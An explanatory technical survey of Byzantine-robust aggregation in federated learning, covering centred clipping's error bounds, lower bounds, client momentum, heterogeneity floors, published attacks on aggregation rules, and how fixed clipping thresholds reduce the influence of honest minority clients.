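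Karimireddy and colleagues use rare outliers to prove that no rule can achieve an error below order δρ². They compare two situations for a model with a single parameter. In the all-honest situation, each client sends ρ/√δ with probability δ/2 and otherwise sends 0. In the attacked situation, every honest client sends 0, and the malicious clients send ρ/√δ about as often as it would appear in the all-honest situation. With 100 clients, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the server receives about five values of 3.16 and 95 zeros in both situations. The correct estimate is 0.16 if the five clients are honest and 0 if they are malicious, but no rule can tell from the data which is true.

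The right answers differ by ρ√δ/2, so the squared gap is δρ²/4. The theorem has δρ², but the proof supports only the smaller constant, and a rule whose output falls between the two answers can lower it further. Like δτ, the gap depends on the malicious fraction and not on the number of clients. Above δ = 1/2 the error is unbounded, because the server has no way to determine which of two groups is honest.

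### The guarantee for centred clipping

For malicious fractions up to 0.1, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after l passes the expected squared distance from the honest mean is at most

(9.7δ)^l · 3 · (squared starting error) + 4000δρ²

The second term halves when the malicious fraction halves, and it is zero when there are no attackers or when all honest updates agree. It has the same form as the lower bound, and in that sense no rule can improve on centred clipping by more than a constant factor.

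The constant is very large, though. At δ = 0.1, each pass shrinks the effect of the starting error by only 3%, so halving it takes 23 passes. The remaining term in the squared error is 400ρ², which corresponds to a distance of 20 times the spread. If the server simply copied the update of one random honest client, its expected squared error would be at most ρ²/2, which is 800 times smaller. The guarantee is tighter than this crude method's bound only if fewer than one client in 8,000 is malicious.

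Most of the 4000 comes from the way the proof obtains a starting point that is statistically independent of the updates being clipped. It splits the clients into two groups, runs centred clipping on the larger group to find a starting point, and then makes one pass over the smaller group. The starting point's squared error is guaranteed only to be within about 154ρ². If an independent starting point with expected squared error B² is already available, a single pass leaves a squared error of at most 8δB² + 22δρ². When B is no larger than ρ, this is at most 30δρ², or 3ρ² at δ = 0.1. The proof sets the threshold in proportion to √((ρ² + B²/3)/δ), which has the same form as √(S/b) above. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants and believe the split is unnecessary.

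Not all later analyses have improved on this. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives comparable bounds for several rules, but uses ζ, the largest distance of any honest vector from the honest mean, instead of the average spread. Its bound for centred clipping ends in 8000δζ². The table gives the guaranteed squared error as a multiple of ζ², after enough passes to eliminate the starting error. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

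| Rule | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Geometric median | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Krum | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Centred clipping | 800 | 80 |

Every honest vector is within ζ of the mean by definition, so any entry above 1 is a worse guarantee than copying an arbitrary honest client would give. When δ is small, the guarantees for the trimmed mean and centred clipping fall in proportion to δ, but those for the geometric median and Krum stay near 4 and 8 even as δ approaches zero.

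The bound 2bS of Gaucher and colleagues gives a much better constant for a slightly modified centred clipping. The server resets τ at every pass to the 2f-th largest distance from v, and divides the sum of clipped differences by n − f instead of n. It therefore needs to know f, or a reasonable upper limit on it. The honest weights then add up to 1, b is f/(n − f), and S is the honest variance V plus the squared distance B² from v to the honest mean. One pass reduces the squared error to at most 2b(V + B²). At δ = 0.1 the factor 2b is 2/9, and repeated passes reduce the squared error to at most 2V/7. Since V is at most ρ²/2 on average, that is about 0.14ρ², compared with 400ρ². The general limit is δρ²/(1 − 3δ), for any malicious fraction δ below a third. The comparison suggests that the 400ρ² mostly reflects the original proof and is a poor guide to how centred clipping performs.

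### Rules without memory

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that attackers can defeat every rule without memory, meaning any rule whose result would stay the same if clients swapped their vectors within a round. The attackers make small pushes in a constant direction, which can each pass for ordinary training noise but add up over many rounds.

In this setting, each client sends one gradient per round, computed on a random batch, with variance σ². The loss has curvature μ, so a small μ means a flat loss and small gradients near the optimum. The proof again compares two situations that look alike. In the first, all clients are honest and the true loss is μx²/2 − Gx, with its minimum at x = G/μ. Most gradients equal μx, and a rare few, with probability p = δ/6, equal μx − σ/√p. Their average is the true gradient if G = σ√p. In the second, the loss is μx²/2, with its minimum at 0. Every honest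 gradient is μx, and the malicious clients send the rare values.

In every round the server receives the same collection of numbers in both situations, so it ends up at the wrong minimum in at least one of them. The resulting excess loss is of order

δσ²/μ

and more rounds do not reduce it. The flatter the loss, the further apart the two minima are. The argument needs enough clients for the number of rare gradients to stay within the number of attackers in nearly every round.

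A server that records which client sent each gradient can distinguish an attack from honest variation, because the rare gradients always come from the same clients under attack but from different clients each round when everyone is honest. This works only if clients keep their identities. If different clients can be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, even those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

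### How client momentum helps

The server does not have to keep these records itself. With client momentum, each client maintains a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

m_i = (1 − β)·g_i + β·(previous m_i)

With β = 0.9 the average covers roughly the last ten gradients, and with β = 0.99 roughly the last hundred. The noise in honest clients' gradients is independent from round to round, so it largely cancels in the average, while a steady malicious push remains. In the proof, ρ² falls from 2σ² to about 2σ²(1 − β) after enough rounds, a tenfold reduction for β = 0.9. A robust rule's squared error is proportional to δρ², so it falls by the same factor, provided the server lowers τ to match.

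Reducing the noise enough removes the permanent error altogether. When β moves closer to 1 as the planned number of rounds T grows, the average squared length of the true gradient over the run is of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

which goes to zero as T increases. Without attackers the δ disappears, leaving the usual rate for n cooperating clients. The 1/n shrinks as clients join, but δ does not. With 100 clients and a malicious fraction of 0.1, 1/n + δ is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so training needs 11 times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. That calculation leaves out the rule's constant c, which multiplies δ in the full theorem. With c = 4000 the factor is about 40,000 instead of 11, so here too the scaling is more useful than the numbers.

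This scaling seems to be the best possible. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove lower bounds on the number of gradients that any method of this type must compute. For losses that may have many local minima, the number needed to reduce the gradient's length to ε grows with σ²(1/n + δ)/ε⁴, apart from constants, which matches the rate with momentum. They also find that the error remaining after unlimited training is proportional to the differences between clients' data, so it is zero when all honest clients share one distribution.

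Two other analyses agree that memory of past gradients, which momentum provides, reduces error. Otsuka and colleagues, whose method applies each gradient as soon as it arrives, have a leftover error of cδσ² in their guarantee. They note that rules using only current gradients cannot avoid this error and that momentum can remove it. Dong and colleagues study online learning, where data arrive as a stream, and measure regret, the total excess loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. With robust rules alone, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average excess loss per round does not shrink. With momentum, regret grows only with the square root or the logarithm of the number of rounds, depending on the learning rate. They prove the momentum result only for honest clients whose losses follow one distribution.

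All of this assumes that each client takes part often enough to build up an average. In a network of a billion phones, the server may never draw the same phone twice, so client momentum would help little.

### Tests under attack

Karimireddy and colleagues tested centred clipping on photo classification with 25 clients. Five clients were malicious in most attacks and 11 in one, so the malicious fractions were 20% and 44%, well above the theorem's limit of 10%. The attacks included flipped labels, reversed gradients and two methods that hide a consistent bias within the normal variation among honest updates. In a test of one of these hidden attacks, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost a lot of accuracy without momentum. Momentum helped nearly all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every case, with accuracy close to that of training without attackers.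 The original theory therefore seems far too pessimistic about these attacks.

One pass was enough in practice, and the final accuracy changed little between thresholds of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. The paper presents this stability as a strength because the server does not have to tune τ carefully, but it may also mean that clipping contributed little to the result. A threshold of 1,000 probably clips very little, and attacks that stay within the noise can work without long vectors.

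Another test compared centred clipping with Safeguard, a rule by other researchers that uses each client's history to decide whom to exclude from later rounds. Four of ten clients behaved normally at first and then sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. Safeguard excluded them only after applying the vectors once, which ruined the model beyond recovery. Centred clipping withstood the same attack even without momentum, because it limits a client's influence from its first message.

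### Rare digits without rare clients

The best-known experiment in the paper has no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues removed images from a collection of handwritten digits so that each of the ten classes had half as many images as the one before, which left the largest class with about half of the data. They shuffled the images, divided them equally among 16 clients, and had each client compute its gradient on one image at a time.

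Models trained with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum, three rules based on a middle value, learned only the two largest classes. Their accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of those classes in the test data. In a typical round, about 12 of the 16 gradients came from these two classes. Gradients from the same class resemble each other, so the middle value always fell among those from the two largest classes. Similarly, if each client sends +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true mean is 0, but the median of an odd number of clients is always +1 or −1, however many clients there are. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this accuracy limit because they let the rare gradients affect the result.

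This result supports clipping less strongly than it appears to. If the paper's default threshold of τ = 100 applied here, centred clipping may have shortened few gradients and behaved much like a plain average. By default, the trimmed mean discards values in proportion to the malicious fraction, which was zero, so it may have discarded nothing. More importantly, every client drew from the same shuffled data. A client that computed its gradient on a rare digit in one round would probably have a common digit in the next, and over time all 16 clients sent much the same mixture. The experiment had rare examples but no minority clients, so it did not test how centred clipping affects a client whose updates are unusual in every round.

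### An attack through the reference point

An attacker can exploit the reference point that centred clipping relies on. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) observe in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* that malicious clients can work out this point. They can recover the previous round's result by dividing the difference between the last two models they received by the learning rate. By default, the server uses that result as its next reference point.

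Earlier attacks placed their vectors near the honest average to evade rules that look for outliers. Centred clipping instead compares each vector with last round's result, so an attacker who knows that result can place a harmful vector within τ of it and avoid clipping. Özfatura and colleagues redesigned two existing attacks to do this and called the result relocated orthogonal perturbation. It lowered image classification accuracy by up to 33%, and they conclude that centred clipping had given "a false sense of security". The attack worked both when clients shared one distribution and when they did not, and it also succeeded against the geometric median and the trimmed mean.

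The attack is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the total effect of malicious vectors, and very loosely, without guaranteeing that they will be clipped. It does show that centred clipping did well against older attacks partly because those attacks were designed to defeat other defences. Özfatura and colleagues propose a modified defence that resists their attack and whose computing time, like that of centred clipping, grows only in proportion to the number of clients.

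## Error bounds when honest clients differ

If all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, their gradients differ only by noise, which averaging over many rounds removes. But a client whose user writes sevens with a bar differs from the others in the same way every round. Such persistent differences leave an error that more training cannot remove. The size of this error depends on how much the honest clients' gradients differ and how well the server's aggregation rule handles those differences.

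### Measuring disagreement and robustness

Let g_i be the gradient of client i's loss over all of its data, and let ḡ be the average of these gradients over the honest clients. The basic analyses assume that each honest client sends exactly g_i in every round, so there is no noise from small batches. The standard measure of heterogeneity is (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity, which requires that at every possible model

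average of ‖g_i − ḡ‖² over the honest clients ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²

In words, the variance of the honest gradients is at most a constant plus a multiple of the squared length of their average. At the best shared model ḡ is zero, so G measures how strongly the clients still disagree there. B limits how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. (It has nothing to do with the starting error of centred clipping, which the same letter denoted above.)

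Many earlier analyses set B to zero. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that this rules out even simple least-squares regression. In their counterexample, two honest clients fit one parameter θ. One client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0, because its only example has an input of 0. The variance of their gradients is θ²/4, which exceeds any constant once θ is large enough. However, ḡ is θ/2, so the inequality holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

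The robustness coefficient κ describes the server's rule. A rule has coefficient κ against f malicious clients if, for any n vectors and any choice of n − f of them as the honest ones,

‖output − honest mean‖² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest vectors)

The variance is the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean. If the honest vectors are all equal, the variance is zero and the output must equal their mean. The smallest coefficient any rule can have is f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 when three of 30 clients are malicious.

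### The error floor and the breakdown point

Together, the two definitions limit the squared error of the server's gradient to κ(G² + B²‖ḡ‖²). As long as this is smaller than ‖ḡ‖², a suitably short step still lowers the honest clients' average loss. The guarantee of progress ends where the two are equal, at

‖ḡ‖² = κG²/(1 − κB²)

With the best possible κ, the right-hand side becomes fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f). If κB² is 1 or more, the error may be as large as the gradient at any distance from the optimum, so the argument gives no guarantee.

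Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. An algorithm can guarantee a finite error only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and even then there are problems on which its final squared gradient is at least

¼ · fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f)

The breakdown point is a malicious fraction of 1/(2 + B²), which is the usual one half when B is 0 and one third when B is 1. The table gives the floor for 30 clients as a gradient length, in multiples of G.

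| Malicious clients | B² = 0 | B² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.25 | No finite bound |

For example, with three malicious clients and B² = 4, the formula gives ¼ · 3G²/(30 − 18) = G²/16, so the gradient length is at least G/4.

Existing rules have weaker guarantees than the best possible κ would give. For three malicious clients among 30, the proven κ of the trimmed mean is 0.84, while the best possible value is 0.125. With B² = 4, the trimmed mean's κB² is 3.4, so the theory gives no guarantee for this rule, although the malicious share of 10% is below the breakdown point of 17%. Attackers also slow training, because the number of rounds in the guarantee grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κB²). Allouah and colleagues leave open whether this slowdown is unavoidable.

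In an experiment with ten honest clients that each held handwritten digits of a single class, four robust rules all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. The formula gives a breakdown point of a quarter when B² is 2. The result agrees with the theory but doesn't confirm the exact formula, because B is hard to measure and rules with a larger κ than necessary would fail at a smaller malicious fraction anyway.

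B can be large in ordinary problems. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L/μ − 1 is always sufficient, where L is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. If L is ten times μ, B² is 19 and the guarantee covers malicious fractions only up to 1/21 (about 5%). That limit is far above the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for clients that tamper with their data. At 0.1%, the floor on the gradient length is 0.016G.

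### Why more training does not remove the floor

A case with ten clients, two of them malicious, shows why the error has a floor. The model has one parameter θ. Clients 1 and 2 send the gradients of the loss ½(θ − 1)², and the other eight send those of ½θ². The server receives the same gradients either way, but the best model for the honest clients is θ = 2/8 = 0.25 if clients 9 and 10 are malicious and θ = 0 if clients 1 and 2 are.

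The server receives the same gradient from each client in both situations, whatever θ it tries. It therefore ends up at the same θ in both, however many rounds it runs. That θ must be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of the two situations. The squared gradient there is at least 0.0156, which is the value the formula gives for G² = 0.1875 and B = 0. The full proof also varies the curvature of the losses, which introduces B.

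Keeping records of past rounds does not help distinguish honest minority clients from attackers, because an honest minority client sends unusual gradients in every round, as an attacker may. Client momentum reduces the noise but not the differences between clients. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a bound for training with momentum in which the noise terms shrink as training continues, while a term proportional to δG² stays the same. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) combines clipping, two kinds of momentum and a robust aggregation rule. Its analysis no longer needs to assume bounded gradients, but the remaining error still depends on the fraction of malicious clients and the differences between clients.

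### Why a fixed threshold has no finite κ

Suppose ten honest clients all send the same vector of length 10, and the server clips at τ = 1. The variance is zero, so a rule with any finite κ would have to return that vector exactly. The clipped average has length 1, so the squared error is 81, and no finite κ satisfies 81 ≤ κ · 0. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) states the general result that no robust rule keeps a finite κ when updates are first clipped at a fixed threshold.

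If the server simply averages the clipped updates, the threshold can also be too high. Suppose nine honest clients send the same vector of length 0.5 and one malicious client sends a vector of length 1 in the opposite direction. With τ = 1 nothing is clipped, and the average differs from the honest average by 0.15, although the honest variance is again zero.

When all updates have the same length, clipping can shrink the average but doesn't change its direction, so a larger server learning rate can restore the original step. In the case with ten equal vectors, the rate would have to be ten times as large. When lengths differ, clipping can also change the direction, which no learning rate can restore. Suppose eight clients send (1, 0) and two send (0, 10). Their average is (0.8, 2), which points 68 degrees away from the majority's direction. After clipping at 1, the average is (0.8, 0.2),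 only 14 degrees away. A larger learning rate also multiplies the malicious contribution, so with a tenfold rate, an attacker limited to τ/n per round could move the model by 10τ/n.

A better defence of fixed thresholds is that κ has to cover vectors of every length, while real updates stay within some range. If τ exceeds the length of every honest update and a robust rule follows the clipping, clipping changes only malicious vectors and the rule keeps its coefficient. But it is hard to find one threshold that works throughout training and against different attacks. Allouah and colleagues ran a test with three malicious clients and ten honest clients who held very different handwritten digits, clipping at τ = 2 before applying a robust rule. Clipping protected the model when the attackers reversed their gradients but failed completely when they flipped their labels. Allouah and colleagues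 instead propose adaptive robust clipping, which computes τ from the updates in each round and keeps κ finite.

### The coefficient of centred clipping

Shi and colleagues give centred clipping the coefficient

κ = 18√2 · δ · √(n − f)

With three malicious clients among 30, this is 13.2, about 16 times the trimmed mean's value and 106 times the lower bound. It also grows with the number of clients. With 30 malicious clients among 300, it is 41.8, while the lower bound stays at 0.125.

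A finite coefficient for centred clipping requires an assumption about the starting point v. When the honest vectors all equal x, one pass with a positive threshold cannot guarantee the output x, because the attackers can shift the result. With a threshold of zero the output is v, so v must already equal x. The coefficient can therefore hold only if the error of v and the threshold both shrink to zero along with the honest variance. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the one-pass version as taking an initial guess of the honest average and a threshold that depends on the spread. They left choosing that threshold automatically as an open problem.

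The modified version by Gaucher and colleagues, described above, recalculates τ on every pass and does much better in theory. With enough passes, its coefficient approaches 2f/(n − 3f), or 0.29 for three malicious clients among 30. The calculation uses only the variance of the honest vectors, so it holds whether the variance comes from noise or from lasting differences between clients.

### Honest minorities that look like attackers

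The requirement of a finite κ can make the server ignore honest clients even when nobody attacks. Let ten honest clients each send one number. Eight send 0 and two send 1, so the honest mean is 0.2. The server doesn't know that everyone is honest and uses a rule built to tolerate f̂ = 2 attackers. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The rule's output depends only on the ten numbers.
2. Its guarantee must hold for any eight clients that could be the honest ones.
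3. The eight clients that sent 0 are one such group, and their variance is zero.
4. With a finite κ, the error relative to that group's mean must also be zero, so the output is 0.
5. The same ten numbers give the same output when all ten clients are honest.

The two minority clients therefore have no influence on the output, even if they send 1,000 instead of 1. The same steps apply to any n − f̂ clients at 0 and f̂ clients at 1. If the majority's numbers vary a little, the output can differ from their mean by up to √κ times those numbers' standard deviation, however far away the minority is.

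The reasoning is valid, so a server can avoid the conclusion only by giving up one of the premises. Norm clipping does not satisfy the premise that κ is finite. With τ = 1, it leaves all ten numbers unchanged and returns 0.2, which is correct if everyone is honest and wrong by 0.2 if the two unusual clients are malicious. With τ = 0.5, it returns 0.1, which is wrong by 0.1 in either case, and no rule can have a smaller worst-case error here. The lack of a finite κ therefore helps the minority in this example. However, to choose the right threshold, the server would need to know how far the minority is from the other clients. If the two clients sent 10 instead, the honest mean would be 2, and clipping at 0.5 would still return 0.1.

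The other option is to give the server more information than the ten numbers. Verified identities would help if they showed that the two unusual clients were trustworthy. A guarantee of at most one attacker would also help, because at least one of the two would then have to be honest. A server with its own examples of barred sevens could test whether an unusual update improves the model on them. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) points out that such examples may resemble clients' private data.

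Karimireddy and colleagues designed an attack called mimic that exploits the server's uncertainty. Every malicious client copies the vector of one honest client. Every vector the server receives then matches an honest update, so the server has nothing to filter out. The attack does harm only by giving one client's data too much weight. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them malicious.

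| Rule | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93% | 93% |
| Centred clipping | 93% | 92% |
| Geometric median | 93% | 79% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91% | 64% |
| Krum | 90% | 37% |

The plain average did best because five copies of a legitimate update can do only limited harm. Centred clipping did almost as well, but its threshold was at least 10 in these experiments, so it may have clipped few updates and behaved much like the average.

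### When one model suits every client

The floor is proportional to G², so it disappears if a single model can fit every honest client's data, because all honest gradients are then zero at the optimum. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the optimum in this case despite attackers, provided that B² is below 1/(60cδ), where c is the constant in the rule's error bound. They argue that large neural networks usually come close to such a fit. As the honest gradients shrink together, a malicious one becomes easier to recognise. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) also notes that attackers who deviate stand out as outliers when G is zero.

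A server needs an aggregation rule with a finite κ if its error is to shrink as the honest clients come to agree. Clipping at a fixed threshold τ and then averaging is not such a rule, because the limit on the malicious clients' influence, δτ, stays the same as the honest gradients shrink.

For G to reach zero, the clients' data must also be compatible. One model can learn that sevens with and without a bar are both sevens. But if two people complete "my favorite restaurant is" with different names, a model given only those words cannot match both perfectly, so G stays above zero.

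For regression, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, derive the amount of disagreement from the data instead of assuming values for G and B. Each client has its own true relation between inputs and outputs and draws fresh examples in every round. In the linear case the honest variance has three parts:

- A constant part comes from the differences between the clients' true relations.
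- Noise in the outputs adds a part that shrinks as clients use more examples per round.
- The third part grows with the distance between the current model and the clients' true relations. It corresponds to B², and its coefficient also falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

The third part shrinks as training brings the model closer to the optimum, but the constant part remains. Using enough examples per round makes B² small enough for any fixed κ, but it does not remove the floor, which is still proportional to κ times the differences between the true relations.

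This result depends on an assumption that excludes many minority clients. Toso and colleagues assume that every client's inputs have the same covariance in the linear case and the same distribution in the nonlinear case. With unlimited examples, all clients' losses in the linear case then have the same curvature, so the difference between two clients' gradients is the same at every model and B is zero. In the least-squares counterexample of Allouah and colleagues, B is nonzero because clients have different inputs, and more examples would not change that. Inputs also differ between clients in handwriting data, because writers draw the same digit differently.

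### The cost of preparing for too many attackers

A server has to choose f̂, the number of attackers its rule should withstand, without knowing the true number f. Chen and colleagues prove that a guess below f can make the error arbitrarily large. A guess above f is safe but costs accuracy, because the coefficient of any such rule is at least

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

The ten numbers above illustrate this. With f = 0 and f̂ = 2, the output is wrong by 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. Dividing that by the honest variance of 0.16 gives 0.25, which equals 2/(10 − 0 − 2). Chen and colleagues also prove that the error persists through training. On some problems, the squared gradient cannot settle below f̂G²/(n − f − f̂), even if every malicious client behaves honestly.

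The cost was measured by training a photo classifier on 16 clients with the trimmed mean, which dropped the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values. In the runs with attackers, four clients sent random vectors.

| f̂ | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very different data | Four attackers, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 79.5% | 62.3% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 53.0% | 9.2% |
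| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 43.7% |

Without attackers, raising f̂, the guessed number of attackers, from 0 to 7 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points when clients had similar data and by 22 points when their data were very different. With four attackers, accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from random guessing on ten classes whenever f̂ was below 4. At f̂ = 4, the model was more accurate with attackers than without them, perhaps because the rule removed the attackers' extreme values instead of honest clients' values.

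The theorem applies to rules that use f̂ to set the clipping threshold and keep κ finite, but not to clipping at a fixed threshold, which has no finite κ for any f̂. For the rules it covers, the disputed choice of how many attackers to expect directly affects honest clients. If one of 1,000 clients is malicious but the server prepares for 100, the smallest possible κ rises from 0.001 to 0.11.

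## Why a tight threshold suppresses honest minority clients

A rule with a finite κ must sometimes ignore a distant minority completely. Clipping at a fixed threshold never does that, but it can reduce the minority's influence to almost nothing by changing the weights in the average. Clipping multiplies client i's update by the factor

α_i = min(1, τ/‖Δ_i‖)

so the server computes

(α_1Δ_1 + … + α_nΔ_n)/n

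Clipping the updates before averaging them gives the same result as leaving them unclipped and giving each client the weight α_i/n. A client whose update is five times as long as τ therefore gets a fifth of the weight of an unclipped client. Nobody chooses these weights directly, and they change from round to round with the lengths of the updates.

### Two groups that want different models

Suppose the model has a single parameter x. For 90% of clients the loss is ½x², which is lowest at x = 0. For the other 10% it is ½(x − 10)², which is lowest at x = 10. All clients are honest, and in each round every client trains until x minimizes its own loss. Each majority client therefore sends the update −x, and each minority client sends 10 − x.

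Without clipping, the updates balance when 0.9x = 0.1(10 − x), which gives x = 1. This value also minimizes the average loss. At that point, the majority's updates have length 1 and the minority's have length 9.

A threshold below 9 shortens the minority's updates to τ and leaves the majority's unchanged. The balance becomes 0.9x = 0.1τ, so training settles at x = τ/9. With τ = 2 and a start at 0, the model moves to 0.2 in the first round and to 0.22 in the second, and then stays there. The minority's updates now have length 9.78, so their factor is 2/9.78, or about 0.2. The minority's share of the total weight falls from 10% to

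0.1 × 0.2045 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2045) = 2.2%

The clipped model settles at τ/9, whatever the minority's target is. If these clients' best value were 1,000 instead of 10, the unclipped optimum would be 100, but the clipped model would still settle at 0.22.

If attackers who send +τ in every round replace the minority, the balance is again 0.9x = 0.1τ, and the model again settles at τ/9. But the correct answer is now 0, because only the majority is honest.

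| τ | Weight of the honest minority | Model with an honest minority | Model with a hostile 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 10% | 1 | 2 |

Up to τ = 9, the threshold limits attackers and the honest minority equally. The model's error is 1 − τ/9 if the 10% are honest and τ/9 if they are hostile, and these errors add up to 1. Above 9, clipping no longer affects the honest clients, so raising τ further only lets attackers push the model further away.

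A tight threshold can do more harm than good when attackers are much rarer than minority clients. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and 10% of the honest ones belong to the minority, a threshold of 9 lets the attackers move the model by only about 0.01. Lowering the threshold to 2 would cut that to about 0.002, but would also move the model 0.78 away from the honest optimum. A tight threshold can still make sense against a backdoor on inputs that no honest client holds, where even small malicious contributions add up.

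### From the mean to the median

Clipping can also be described as a change in the losses that training minimises. The Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics, assigns to a distance u the value

- u²/2 if u is at most τ
- τu − τ²/2 if u is greater than τ

The Huber loss grows with the square of the distance up to τ and linearly beyond it. With τ = 2, increasing the distance from 10 to 20 raises the ordinary loss u²/2 from 50 to 200, but the Huber loss only from 18 to 38. The slope of the Huber loss is u up to the threshold and τ beyond it, which is also the length of a clipped update. Clipped training in the two-group example is therefore the same as unclipped training on Huber losses. Zhang and colleagues derive this link for linear regression with one parameter, where the number of local steps also reweights the clients. They note that the altered losses are generally hard to write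 down for models with more parameters.

With a large τ, every client falls in the quadratic part of the loss, and the best shared value is the mean of the clients' targets. As τ approaches zero, nearly every client falls in the linear part. Each then pulls on the model equally, however far away its target is, and the model settles at the geometric median of the targets, the point with the smallest total distance to them.

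If more than half of the clients share one target, the geometric median is that target, so a minority has no influence in the limit. Disagreement within the majority gives the minority some influence. Suppose the majority's targets are spread evenly between −5 and 5 instead of all being 0, with the minority still at 10. The mean is still 1, but the median is 0.56, so the minority keeps about half of the effect it has on the mean. If the minority's target were 100, the mean would rise to 10, but the median would still be 0.56.

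When clients split into equal halves with different best values, the median is not unique, and clipping can leave the model stuck where it starts. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (Islamov, Horváth and colleagues, 2025) restates an example with two clients whose best values are 3 and −3. With τ = 1, a model that starts anywhere between −2 and 2 never moves, because the clipped gradients are +1 and −1 and cancel. *EPISODE* (2023) gives an asymmetric version, in which the model stays at 0 although the optimum is −½.

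Training can stop at a point where the average loss is still very steep. *Clip21* (Khirirat, Horváth and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two clients whose gradients are βx and −αx, with β larger than α. Once both gradients are longer than the threshold τ, they cancel after clipping, however large β is. Training stalls completely in this way only when the two sides have equal numbers of clients. With unequal groups, the model settles at a definite but wrong point, such as the 0.22 above.

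Centred clipping has a similar link to the median, but within a single round. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2023) proposes that the server output the vector with the smallest total Huber loss to all the clients' vectors. A large threshold gives their mean and a threshold near zero gives their geometric median, both weighted by data size. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that centred clipping is equivalent to this method. The two are equivalent because repeated passes stop changing v when the clipped differences from v sum to zero, which is also the condition for the smallest total Huber loss. A single pass may leave v far from that point.

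On hospital data, centred clipping fell between the two extremes. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, trained models on three medical datasets, each divided among four or six real institutions or regions. He measured each participant's actual weight in the aggregate relative to its equal share, so a value of 1 means that the participant lost no weight. These runs had no attackers, although the server was configured to defend against one.

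| Data | Least influential participant | Its share of the training data | Influence, centred clipping | Influence, geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Switzerland | 6% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | Western US | 19% | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Skin lesions | Centre 0 | 53% | 0.83 | 0.43 |

In the cancer and skin data, centred clipping reduced the least influential participant's weight much less than the geometric median did. In the heart data, the two rules reduced it by about the same amount. In each dataset, the same participant had the least influence under both rules, as expected if both discount distant updates.

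A threshold high enough to leave every honest client unclipped also lets attackers shift the result further. In an example from Wang and colleagues, half of the honest vectors lie at one point and half at another, all at distance G from the honest mean. With a tenth of clients malicious, their formula sets the threshold at 3G when the server starts from that mean. No honest vector is clipped, but attackers who all push in the same direction shift the result by 0.3G in one pass. The more the honest vectors differ, the higher this threshold has to be and the larger the shift can be. Wang and colleagues instead propose a truncated-quadratic rule, which ignores vectors beyond the threshold.

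### Why the lengths matter

Zhang and colleagues give a three-client problem in which clipping changes the answer although no group is obviously a minority. The losses are

- ½(x − 4)²
- ½(2x − 1)²
- ½(6x + 1)²

At x = 0 the gradients are −4, −2 and 6, which sum to zero, so 0 is the optimum. Clipping at 1 changes them to −1, −1 and 1, and the model moves right until it settles at ½, where the clipped gradients are −1, 0 and 1. The third loss had balanced the other two because its gradient was large, and clipping reduces that gradient from 6 to 1.

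The clients' own best values are 4, ½ and −1/6, so clipping has moved the model to their median, ½. This agrees with the Huber account, even though the unclipped optimum here is 0 rather than the mean of the three values. The optimum differs from the mean because a steep loss has more weight in the average than a flat one.

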